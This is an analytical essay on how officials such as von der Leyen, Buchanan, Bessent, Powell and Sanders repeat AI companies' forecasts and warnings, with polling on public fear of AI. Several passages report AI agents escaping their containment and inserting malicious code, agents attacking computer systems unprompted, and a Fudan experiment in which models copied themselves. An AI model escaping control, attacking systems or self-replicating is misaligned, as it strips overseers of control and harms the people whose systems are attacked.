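The clearest case began with a remark about AI in a speech about the EU budget. On 20 May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called for a more flexible budget in her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025). The EU plans its spending seven years at a time, and she complained that officials had allocated 90 per cent of the current budget from the start and that less than 4 per cent was flexible.

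She gave AI as her first example of why this was too little. When governments negotiated the current budget, she said, people thought AI would not approach human reasoning until around 2050, but now "we expect this to happen already next year". Her next example was natural disasters.

She mentioned no danger from AI, so the forecast wasn't a warning. She used it only to argue for keeping money in reserve, and the argument hardly depended on it. She also said that nobody could know where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget period, which is a good reason for a reserve whether human-like reasoning arrives in 2026 or in 2050.

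### The Commission's sources

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group in Dublin, asked the Commission for the documents behind the forecast and waited about three months for an answer. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech*, the Commission cited its staff's professional knowledge and a review of the scientific literature. It also named four experts: Yoshua Bengio, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

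On 10 November the ICCL published an open letter asking von der Leyen to retract the statement. Seventy-three scientists from Europe and North America had signed it, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025), and by 14 November it had more than 200 academic signatories. CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims* lists computer science, psychology and sociology among their fields. Some signatories therefore knew a lot about human reasoning, but not necessarily about what next year's models would do.

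A Czech blog post, *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), quotes the letter at length. The scientists wrote that von der Leyen had relied on claims by Amodei, Huang and Altman, which they called "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". They thought repeating such claims without checking them independently damaged Europe's reputation as a source of scientific knowledge, particularly during "a significant speculative bubble to which baseless AI hype is contributing".

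The passage about her sources leaves out Bengio, the Commission's staff and the scientific literature. *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025) also lists only the three executives, so readers of either would think she had asked only people with something to sell. Bengio has no AI product to promote. The scientists could have mentioned him and still complained that three of the four experts ran companies that gain from high expectations.

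The Commission enforces the EU's AI Act and buys AI for its own offices. In the letter, the scientists also argued that if its president treats the companies' forecasts as fact, her staff will find it harder to question what the same companies tell them about their products. A civil servant who doubts a supplier's claims would have to contradict the president as well.

In its press release *Scientists call on the President of the European Commission to retract AI*, the ICCL accused the Commission President of "promoting AI hype that serves these companies" instead of dealing with discrimination, invasions of privacy and the theft of creative work. The accusation concerns effect rather than her motives.

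The Commission didn't defend the forecast as she had worded it. A spokesperson said in RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI next year, only saying that progress had been faster than older forecasts suggested and that planning should therefore stay flexible. This didn't quite contradict her, because approaching human reasoning isn't the same as reaching human level. But "we expect this to happen already next year" is a prediction, and the milder version would have supported her budget argument just as well.

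The reply about her sources included a link to an address associated with ChatGPT. L'Indipendente reports that the ICCL cited this link as evidence in a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the EU's institutions, that the Commission had used generative AI in public documents without saying so. Someone at the Commission may therefore have used ChatGPT to help justify a forecast that rested partly on the word of the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes it. A source that a chatbot finds can still be sound, but the link raises the possibility that staff collected some of the evidence after the speech.

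### Weak sources and a fairly good forecast

The sourcing was poor even with Bengio on the list. None of the four named experts was known for expecting slow progress, and three had a financial interest in fast progress. The Commission could have used a more balanced source, the first *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio and about a hundred other experts published in January 2025. The EU and some 30 countries had nominated advisers for it. The report said that experts disagreed about the pace of future progress, which could be anything from slow to extremely rapid.

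In *Politicians like experts, AI has visionaries, and that’s a problem*, Walsh (2025) sensibly suggests that officials should assume that what industry figures tell them, whether true or false, is partial and that the speaker wants something.

However, the forecast turned out to be more accurate than its sources justified. AI's recent results in mathematics and programming are strong evidence that it has approached human reasoning in those fields, though it still does much worse at vaguely specified work and at tasks that need judgement. Von der Leyen didn't define human reasoning, so whether her forecast came true fully or only in part depends on how strictly the term is read.

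CADE reports that the scientists stressed that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. That went too far, because METR had published its chart of time horizons two months before the speech, and the trend was a reason to expect rapid progress. It was not enough to predict a date for something as vague as human reasoning.

The other half of von der Leyen's comparison, the year 2050, has had less attention. The Commission may have taken it from surveys of AI researchers in the 2010s, whose typical estimates fell between about 2040 and the early 2060s. But those surveys mostly asked when machines would do nearly every job or task as well as people, which is much harder than approaching human reasoning. If the date did come from them, she compared an old forecast with a new forecast of an easier achievement, which made expectations appear to have moved further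 than they had.

Even if a forecast proves correct, an official who based it only on the claims of companies that stood to gain from it should consult independent experts next time. A record of accurate forecasts might justify listening to the companies too, and Benjamin Todd found that AI companies' leaders were only slightly too optimistic over 18 months. But nobody had that record in May 2025, and some of the executives' forecasts circulating then did not come true by their deadlines.

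Repeating a company's forecast can mislead people even if the forecast is right, because they may count the same evidence twice. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that human-like reasoning will arrive next year, or odds of 1 to 9. She thinks any informed source is three times as likely to predict it if it is coming as if it isn't. After hearing Altman predict it, she moves to odds of 3 to 9, or 25 per cent. After hearing the European Commission predict it too, she moves to 9 to 9, or 50 per cent. But if the Commission was only repeating Altman, she should have stayed at 25 per cent.

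An official could add to a bubble in this way without making any claim of her own. Nobody has shown that this happened here, and few investors would have looked to a conference on the EU budget for news of AGI. Far more people probably learned of the sentence from the scientists' letter than from the speech.

### From a forecast to European policy

Kris Shrishak of the ICCL and Abeba Birhane, who studies AI accountability at Trinity College Dublin, both signed the letter. A week later, they argued in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025) that such forecasts were already shaping EU policy. The Commission's plan for making Europe an "AI continent" says that the next generation of models should bring a leap in abilities "towards Artificial General Intelligence". Another strategy encourages organisations to consider AI as a possible solution in every important decision. Germany's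 digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said that machines now surpass people in intelligence, and endorsed Huang in the same speech.

Shrishak and Birhane also point out that the Commission expects to spend about €7 million over three years on a generative AI system for its staff. They add that the EU wants to triple its data centre capacity within five to seven years, although data centres already used 22 per cent of the electricity in Ireland in 2024, and 48 per cent in the Dublin area in 2023.

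The electricity use is a serious problem, but these examples don't show that belief in AGI caused it. An office chatbot needs to be useful now, whether or not AGI arrives. Governments may want more data centres to run ordinary AI or to depend less on American companies. To show that the forecast influenced policy, critics would need to identify a decision that the Commission would have made differently if it had expected slower progress.

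The Commission has also repeated an unreliable figure about AI that was unrelated to AGI. In September 2025 Ekaterina Zaharieva, the EU's research commissioner, said that AI could increase patent filings in materials science by almost 40 per cent. Science|Business, a news service for research policy, concluded that the figure probably came from a paper by a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). MIT had disowned the paper four months earlier because it had no confidence in the data. The Commission didn't deny that this was the source, and pointed to an article in Nature that doesn't mention AI's effect on patents. No chief executive had misled Zaharieva, so part of the problem seems to be how the Commission checks good news about AI.

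Von der Leyen relied on company leaders much more openly a year later. In her State of the Union address to the European Parliament on 16 September 2026, four days after Amodei published his essay on pacing, she said that AI could enable hacking "on a level we never thought possible" and that models able to improve themselves were a growing danger. According to *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026), she then told members that the chief executives of the most advanced companies wanted to slow down. "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too," she said.

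The chief executives weren't as clear as that. Stanciuc (2026), in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*, points out that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had taken the opposite position the day before, arguing that competition already gives companies a reason to build AI safely. Even if the executives had all agreed, von der Leyen's rule would be a poor one, because she would presumably not have followed it if they had clearly told her that their products were safe.

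But this time she also had evidence that didn't depend on anyone's forecast. She mentioned recent cases in which AI agents had escaped the environments meant to contain them and inserted malicious code, as well as the developers' concerns after the Hugging Face incident, which METR had investigated. These cases are a much better reason for a regulator to act than a chief executive's opinion about next year, though they don't show that AI will become uncontrollable.

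Soares and Jahangir collected the reactions. Cori Crider, who runs the Future of Tech Institute, wasn't pleased to hear Amodei's rhetoric "copied almost wholesale". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 pause letter, called the president "unusually direct" about the risks but thought Europe still lacked clear limits and independent evaluation of the most powerful systems. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which investigates lobbying, found it ironic that she praised guardrails while the Commission was working with the industry to loosen the EU's digital rules.

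Vranken's complaint is the most damaging because it concerns what the Commission does rather than whom it quotes. Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reported that von der Leyen promised to invite the leading AI companies to discuss how public authorities could support their efforts to slow down, and pledged closer work on safety with Canada, Britain and others. Yet Stanciuc notes that the EU already has enforcement powers over the same companies' models. If a regulator believes a company's warning, it can demand test results and safety plans. Asking the company how to help is a much gentler response, which companies would find easy to welcome.

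### Ben Buchanan and the limits of what governments know

Ben Buchanan was President Biden's special adviser on AI. In March 2025, six weeks after Biden left office, Buchanan discussed AGI on the journalist Ezra Klein's New York Times podcast. Klein began by saying that people from AI laboratories and government kept telling him that AGI was about to arrive, probably within two or three years.

Buchanan broadly agreed, but more cautiously. He wasn't sure that a system able to do almost any mental task a person can would appear within about four years, but he expected something like it. The Times called the episode *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*. Someone who saw only the title could have thought the government had secret proof, but Buchanan had offered a qualified judgement.

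Gary Marcus replied that the forecast was probably wrong, as he had said of many others. It is too early to judge, because Buchanan's forecast covers Trump's second term, which runs until January 2029. AI has since progressed faster than most experts expected, so the forecast looks more reasonable now than when Marcus criticised it.

In the same interview, Buchanan gave a reason officials depend on companies for information. The US Defense Department had funded most of the revolutionary technologies of the previous century, including nuclear weapons, space flight and the early internet, so the government understood them before almost anyone else. Private companies funded modern AI, so an official who wants to know what the newest models can do has to ask their developers or find a way to test the models independently.

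The Biden administration tried to reduce officials' dependence on company claims. The executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to tell the government the results of their safety tests, and the Commerce Department set up an institute that could test models itself. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. If the government gives up its own sources of information, its officials may rely more on what companies choose to tell them.

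Buchanan's best defence against the charge of repeating marketing is that his colleagues had acted on concerns about AI before the marketing began. In October 2022 the administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China, partly because of AI's military uses. ChatGPT hadn't been released yet, and the first of the famous open letters came five months later. The policy cost Nvidia a great deal of business, which makes it a poor example of officials doing what an AI company wanted. However, some of Nvidia's customers, including Anthropic, later campaigned for stricter limits, so the policy did come to have support among AI companies.

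Klein also asked what the government should do if AI suddenly replaced large numbers of workers, and Buchanan had no detailed plan. It was fairer to criticize him for this than for believing in AGI. If officials really expect machines to do most mental work within a few years, they should prepare for unemployment as well as compete with China. When they prepare only for the parts of a forecast that suit them, listeners may wonder how firmly they believe the rest.

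### The bank chiefs and Claude Mythos

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of large American banks to a meeting on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it was withholding Claude Mythos Preview. Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure the banks knew about the danger from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their computer systems.

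Some people mocked the meeting as free advertising for Anthropic, and it's easy to see why. Two of the most powerful financial officials in the world had treated the company's new product as a possible threat to the banking system, in front of some of its richest potential customers. JPMorgan Chase was already a partner in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, and its competitors now had another reason to ask for access.

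Officials can sensibly act on a warning without believing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Bessent and Powell thought there was only a 5 per cent chance that Anthropic had described the danger accurately. If it had, attacks would cost the banks $10 billion, and $100 million of urgent repairs would halve that loss. The repairs would then save $250 million on average, so the officials should call the meeting even though they think the company is probably exaggerating. If they put the chance at 1 per cent, the average saving would be only $50 million, less than the cost of the repairs, and they should not call it.

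The same reasoning is much less useful for a forecast about AGI. Bank staff knew they could respond to Mythos by searching for flaws, installing updates and watching for intruders. Most of this work would also protect banks from ordinary criminals, even if Mythos proved less capable than claimed. Someone who hears that AI will approach human reasoning next year has no equivalent list of tasks.

Anthropic's claim was also about an existing model, so outsiders could test it. The UK's AI Security Institute did so and largely supported the company's description. The officials acted on the day of the announcement, before the public could see such results, but they didn't have to wait years to learn whether acting had been a mistake.

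Bessent and Powell might still have given Anthropic less free publicity by briefing the banks on AI and hacking in general, without presenting one company's product as the reason. This would also have been more accurate, because within weeks a model from OpenAI nearly matched Mythos in the British tests. Banks needed protection against more than Anthropic's model, since their most likely attackers would use whatever model they could get.

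### Bernie Sanders and the jobs forecast

The Law and Political Economy (LPE) Project, a network of mostly left-leaning legal scholars, criticised Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont for accepting the AI industry's forecasts even though he opposes the industry. Sanders says that a few billionaires are building AI to enrich themselves and that working people will suffer for it.

Sanders does repeat company claims. He often quotes Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and Elon Musk's that AI and robots will replace all jobs. In October 2025 his staff on the Senate committee that deals with labour published a report warning that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years, well over half of the jobs in the country. They produced the figure by asking ChatGPT to assess how far the technology could replace workers in each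 occupation.

ChatGPT has no special knowledge of the labour market in 2035. It bases its answers on patterns in what people have written, which includes a great deal about AI taking jobs. Sanders's staff therefore took a prediction that came partly from the industry and the journalists who cover it, ran it through the industry's best-known product and published the result as a warning about the industry. This is a clear example of criticism that relies on hype.

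Sanders quotes the executives because they control hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, and he takes their statements that they expect to replace workers as an admission of what they are trying to do. He wants workers to share the gains through a shorter working week, a tax on companies that replace people with machines, and seats on company boards. In December 2025 he also called for a halt to building new data centres, to give democracy time to catch up with the technology. He has also taken up Geoffrey Hinton's fear of losing control of AI, although most of his proposals are about work.

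Sanders is right that the forecasts are good evidence of what the executives intend, but they are much weaker evidence of what AI will be able to do. A company that promises investors it will replace 10,000 accountants has revealed its plans, but its software may still make too many mistakes to replace 100. Sanders tends to treat both the plans and the capabilities as settled, though AI has so far affected employment much less than its progress on tests would suggest.

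Accepting the forecast can also hurt the workers he wants to protect. Suppose a call-centre union could win a 5 per cent pay rise by threatening to strike, and the employer says it will replace strikers with AI. If the workers know that the software can't yet handle most calls, they can hold out for 5 per cent. If a senator they trust has told them that machines will soon do nearly all of their work, they may settle for 1 per cent, even though the employer couldn't have carried out its threat.

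Denying the forecast is risky because it may come true. Telling mathematicians in 2024 not to worry about AI would have been bad advice. A union might do better to ask for a contract that protects its members whether or not the forecast is right. For example, the contract could require the employer to negotiate before introducing AI and to retrain anyone whose job disappears. Sanders could support such contracts without claiming to know how many jobs will be lost.

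### Where the criti-hype objection fits

These officials did different things with what they had heard, so one word doesn't describe them all equally well.

| Case | What the official did | Main basis | Was it a warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von der Leyen, May 2025 | Repeated a forecast | Three executives, Bengio, staff knowledge and literature | No |
| Buchanan, March 2025 | Gave a forecast close to the laboratories' own | His experience in government | Partly |
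| Bessent and Powell, April 2026 | Warned about one product | Anthropic's account of Mythos | Yes |
| Sanders, from 2025 | Built policy on an assumption | Executives' forecasts and a ChatGPT estimate | Yes |
| Von der Leyen, September 2026 | Built policy on an assumption | Executives' statements and recent incidents | Yes |

Von der Leyen's 2025 speech doesn't meet Lee Vinsel's definition of criti-hype, because she didn't criticise AI. The scientists who wrote to her accused her of hype, which was the right word, since they would also have objected to an exaggerated promise about AI's benefits. Buchanan did worry about the risks, but he also thought the United States had to reach AGI before China, so he is closer to a cautious promoter than to a critic.

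Bessent and Powell warned about a product that proved roughly as capable as Anthropic had said. People can reasonably dislike the advertising Anthropic got from the meeting, but they can't call the warning criti-hype unless they show that it exaggerated the danger, and the tests made that harder to argue.

Sanders fits the accusation best, because of his jobs forecast rather than his statements about extinction. He took claims that went beyond the evidence, presented them as a threat and carried them to people who would never have believed an advertisement from OpenAI. The accusation is weakest where it says that this benefits the industry. AI companies might welcome his estimate of their power, but they would hate his proposed taxes and halt to construction. Amodei and Altman softened their own predictions about jobs in 2026, which suggests that they no longer found this warning useful,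 if they ever had.

Von der Leyen's 2026 speech is harder to judge. She turned the companies' claims into a warning and adopted one chief executive's phrase as her policy. But AI had become much more capable since her budget speech, and the escapes she mentioned had happened, so her critics would have to explain which part of her warning was exaggerated.

Officials who must act before anyone knows whether a forecast is right can ask whether their policy would still make sense if the forecast were wrong. Von der Leyen's flexible budget clearly would, since floods alone would justify it, and so would the banks' repairs. So would Sanders's shorter working week, which he was proposing before he began to warn about AI, and his tax on replacing workers, which would collect very little if companies replaced very few. His halt to new data centres is the hardest to defend this way. If AI proved useful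 but not dangerous, the country would have delayed something valuable for no good reason. But if the sceptics are right about a bubble, the halt would also have stopped investors from building data centres that nobody needed.

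## What officials gain or lose by discussing AGI risk

The scientists who wrote to Ursula von der Leyen about her AI forecast feared it would harm Europe's reputation. An official who talks about AGI risk could also lose the public's trust, an election or a promotion. Published criticism is easy to find, but it doesn't show that any of these losses occurred.

Von der Leyen seems to have suffered very little. Her opponents in the European Parliament tried and failed to remove her in January 2026, two months after the letter, but they objected to a trade deal with South America. That September she gave a much stronger warning about AI than the remark the scientists had complained about. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, kept his job after people mocked his meeting with the banks as an advertisement for Anthropic. But both are powerful, and voters and colleagues judge them on many other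 things. A junior official might have more to fear from ridicule.

### Fear of AI and trust in the people who warn about it

Many Americans share the fear of AI that some company leaders express, without trusting those leaders. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Yet 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3 per cent trusted them a lot. Since 73 and 74 add up to 147, at least 47 per cent must belong to both groups.

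Distrust may even cause some of the fear, because people who think an AI company is reckless have more reason to worry about what it will build. A scandal at an AI company could make the public trust its chief executive less and fear extinction more. So the finding that 73 per cent are concerned doesn't show that voters would trust a senator who repeated the companies' warnings.

Quinnipiac also found that 52 per cent of people worried more about humans using AI to do harm, while 33 per cent worried more about AI agents doing harm by themselves. An official who talks only about machines escaping control is therefore addressing the less common of the two fears.

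A Politico poll in September bears more directly on the advertising objection. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 26 per cent thought AI leaders were warning of existential risk as a marketing stunt, while about two thirds saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Landymore concluded that the public was mostly "buying what AI leaders are saying". That goes too far, because he doesn't report how many people thought the warnings were sincere, and some of the other 74 per cent may have had no opinion. People can also believe in the danger for reasons unrelated to what executives say. Still, if the figure is right, only a minority share the hype critics' suspicion of the companies' motives, though that minority includes tens of millions of adults.

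The research company Engagious tested political messages on small groups of liberals and conservatives in July and August, and found some evidence that the messenger matters. The first script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found it fairly convincing but conservatives did not, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

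For the second round, the researchers removed the three executives from the script and described the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. Most participants hadn't heard about it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had a sizable effect and that future dangers no longer seemed implausible. But the groups were small, and Engagious also changed other parts of the script, so the incident may not explain the whole effect.

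Engagious also tested an optimistic script from the other side of the debate. Participants doubted its claims that AI would rapidly improve health, food production and the economy. These groups accepted the danger much more readily than the promise, whereas the hype critics think a frightening account of AI makes people believe in its commercial promise. The participants were voters rather than investors, so this result is more relevant to what a politician might gain than to what a company might.

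### Trust in officials

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), from the polling centre AP-NORC, reports that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. Only 31 per cent approved of how Donald Trump was dealing with AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67 per cent disapproved.

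AP-NORC questioned people between 24 and 28 September, about ten days after Trump had called the alarm a hoax. The poll doesn't establish that the hoax posts cost him support. People might have disapproved because of data centres or jobs, or because they disapprove of nearly everything he does. The poll doesn't show that his opponents gained much either. Labow reports that 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more to handle AI and 21 per cent the Republicans, a difference well within the margin of error. The largest group, 39 per cent, trusted neither.

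Distrust of AI companies doesn't necessarily make people want officials in charge. In a late 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach to developing AI, but voters were divided on who should oversee it: 28 per cent chose the technology industry, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president.

An experiment could measure how warning about AGI affects people's trust in an official. Researchers would show three groups the same warning, attributed to a senator for one group, a professor for another and a chief executive for the third, and ask how much they trusted the speaker. For comparison, a fourth group would read the senator's views on something else. A fifth could read a version of the warning in which the senator cited a company as the source. If critics are right that relying on companies damages officials' credibility, the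 fifth group should trust the senator least.

### Votes

Politicians may not win many votes by talking about extinction, even if voters believe them. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June. Of those voters, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Only about 2 per cent both thought extinction likely and named AI as a top issue, though that share may have grown since the alarm in September.

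The reward also depends on the politician's party, and a Democratic candidate who warns about AI can now expect a friendlier audience than a Republican can. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this outcome rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent by the time of the article, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of Democrats thought AI's risks were very serious, compared with 29 per cent of Republicans.

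Yet Republicans who support rules on AI aren't necessarily at odds with their voters. About 8 in 10 Americans told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, and Labow found similar support in both parties. Conservatives in the Engagious groups disliked "more regulation" but reluctantly accepted specific measures, such as requiring companies to report incidents. Participants supported the measures whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so a politician can campaign for most of these rules without mentioning extinction.

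Industry spending is a clearer danger to candidates than public opinion. The industry-funded committee Leading the Future said little about AI in its advertisements against Alex Bores, so it apparently didn't think voters would reject him for worrying about it. Bores faced an expensive campaign against him because he had sponsored a law, which gives the industry a stronger reason to oppose someone than giving a speech about AGI does.

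### The Senate bill after Coxon's resignation

The most striking claim about a political reward came four days after Jacob Coxon resigned. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited him with bringing together Republican senators Ted Cruz and John Thune and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar, who had taken very different positions on AI. It said all three supported a bill that would let the federal government demand safety tests and stop companies from releasing catastrophically dangerous models.

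Senators were negotiating a bill like this, but the report seems to describe it incorrectly as finished. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that they differed over how far it should go. By 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled and that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November election.

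They were arguing about a draft bill that would have let the commerce secretary ask AI developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, which lawyers call a "duty of care" (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The bill would also have let the government block unsafe models, and it would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Someone who feared AI could object to overriding state laws, since a weak federal law might replace stronger state ones.

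Coxon probably helped to bring the subject to senators' attention, but he can't have started their interest in it. Senators were already discussing a detailed proposal two days after he resigned, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had held hearings on AI together in 2023. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two used the new attention to press for a vote on their own bill. Missouri re-elected Hawley in 2024, so his interest in AI evidently didn't prevent him from winning, though it probably didn't decide the election either.

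Campaigners gave senators a way to take the danger seriously without seeming to speak for the companies. On 16 September, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote to the Senate's leaders that the most advanced AI posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks" and that AI companies "cannot be trusted" to set the rules that protect the public. The coalition asked for binding standards, compulsory independent audits and no weakening of strong state laws. The signatories also included the Future of Life Institute and two groups that have campaigned against corporate power for decades, Public Citizen and Consumer Reports.

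A senator who followed their advice would be hard to accuse of advertising for Anthropic. The hype critics might still think the senator was exaggerating AI's power, but they have also asked for enforceable rules. They would then disagree with the senator more about the reason for the rules than about their content.

### Suspicion from the right

Conservatives who thought the alarm was a political campaign were suspicious of Coxon and of the politicians who repeated his warning. Two days after he resigned, the conservative site Townhall published *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (Bolt, 2026) and declared in the headline that the story had become "a Lot More Complicated". Coxon isn't an official, but a Republican senator who quoted him risked coming under the same suspicion. David Sacks had already included former Biden officials in what he calls the "Doomer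 Industrial Complex", so a Democrat who had served in the Biden administration could expect to be suspected too.

Bessent discussed the danger while distancing himself from the people he disapproved of. In an October interview with Axios, described in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026), he complained of "alarmism without solutions by some of the AI community". He said people in the labs had to accept responsibility for the risks. Asked about executives who wanted regulation, he answered, "Well, then they should slow down."

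According to the same article, the United States was planning to propose a system for warning China about serious AI incidents. When Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York in September, they discussed rogue AI agents and terrorists who might use AI to make biological weapons. So he was criticising the alarmists while treating some of their concerns as a matter for diplomacy.

It isn't hypocritical for governments to prepare for an AI accident without believing that extinction is likely. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union, though rivals, agreed to tell each other at once about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. A similar warning about AI incidents would be useful if an AI agent attacked a hospital by mistake and one government suspected another of sending it.

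Bessent's example suggests that the political penalty depends on how an official talks about AI. He spoke of incidents and staying ahead of China, and he blamed the companies. An official who said the same things about rogue agents but quoted Amodei and asked for a pause would have had a much harder time in an administration whose president had called the alarm a hoax. Even Bessent was constrained, since Trump had said the week before that he didn't want an AI safety deal with China.

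### Jobs in government and afterwards

A few people have found good jobs after working on AI risk in government. Rishi Sunak, who as British prime minister hosted the first international AI safety summit in 2023, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025 and said he would give the money to charity. Elizabeth Kelly, who ran the US AI Safety Institute under Biden, joined Anthropic the same year. So did Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology at Biden's National Security Council.

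Critics can reasonably ask whether the hope of such a job affects what officials say while they are in government. But AI companies also hire politicians who were not known for warning about AI. OpenAI gave a senior job to George Osborne, a former British finance minister, in December 2025. Companies pay former officials for their contacts and their knowledge of government, and would presumably still do so if nobody mentioned extinction. A rule that made officials wait before joining a company they had overseen would reduce the suspicion in all these cases.

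Paul Christiano's appointment shows that colleagues can object to an official's views on AGI without stopping his career. Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, had publicly put the chance of an AI takeover that killed many or most people at 10 to 20 per cent. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that some staff at the US standards agency, NIST, were threatening to resign over his expected appointment to the AI Safety Institute, because they thought his links to effective altruism might compromise the agency's objectivity. The staff were anonymous, so outsiders couldn't tell how many objected. The government still made him the institute's head of AI safety in April.

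After Trump returned to office, officials changed their vocabulary. Wired reported in March 2025 that NIST had removed the phrase "AI safety" from its instructions to outside researchers working with the US AI Safety Institute. In June the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Britain had already renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Officials had apparently decided that "safety" was a political liability, at least in dealing with Washington, but under its new name the British institute kept testing models for dangerous abilities, including the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview.

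Retired officials can speak more freely because they no longer have a government career to protect. In October 2025, Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Military personnel and the president's staff rarely sign public petitions about anything, so the fact that Mullen and Rice had both left office is only weak evidence that serving officials are afraid to sign such statements.

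We would need testimony from officials to show that national security staff avoid AGI for fear of looking gullible or too close to the industry. Such testimony exists for unidentified flying objects. In a 2021 report, the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence wrote that military pilots and analysts had described colleagues ridiculing the subject, and that some witnesses might keep quiet to protect their reputations. It added that the stigma had weakened as senior people began to discuss the subject seriously in public. Something similar may have happened with AGI, but we can't tell from the careers of Christiano, Kelly and Chhabra, who are all known because they worked on AI risk. An analyst who dropped the subject after a colleague laughed would have left no public record.

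### Warnings from Beijing and the United Nations

Some officials who use similar language have no stake in American share prices. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, a 2026 essay in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. In November, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported.

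The Qiushi essay is evidence against one commercial motive for warning about AI, because Qiushi can't plausibly be trying to raise the price of Anthropic's shares. But China has its own reasons to give such warnings. A worldwide slowdown would give its companies time to catch up with American ones, and its government wants other countries to adopt its proposals for governing AI. The Communist Party also has a long-standing interest in controlling any technology that people could use against it.

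An official with nothing to gain can still pass on what a company said, as Guterres did openly in 2023. Two weeks after the May extinction statement, he said that the alarm bells about AI were loudest from the developers who designed it, and that the world had to take their warnings seriously. In July he told the UN Security Council that AI's own creators had warned of catastrophic and existential risks. His speech added very little to the statement for anyone trying to estimate the danger. But his endorsement brought the statement to governments that might have ignored a message from Silicon Valley, which is how the hype critics think a company's story spreads.

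At its July meeting, the Security Council heard not only from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, but also from Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who said AI carried a risk of human extinction. Zeng had also signed the May statement, so he and the American executives already knew something of each other's arguments. In March 2024 several leading Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, met Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton in Beijing. Together they called for limits on AI that could copy or improve itself without human approval. Chinese officials could have learned to worry about AI from their own scientists, who had been discussing it with Western academics.

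Chinese researchers have also produced their own evidence. In December 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that it had told models from Meta and Alibaba to copy themselves onto a computer. Meta's model succeeded in half of the trials and Alibaba's in nine out of ten. The researchers had given the models suitable tools and instructions, so the experiment showed that they could copy themselves, not that they would do so unprompted. But Meta was not warning about extinction, and neither company had designed the test to impress investors.

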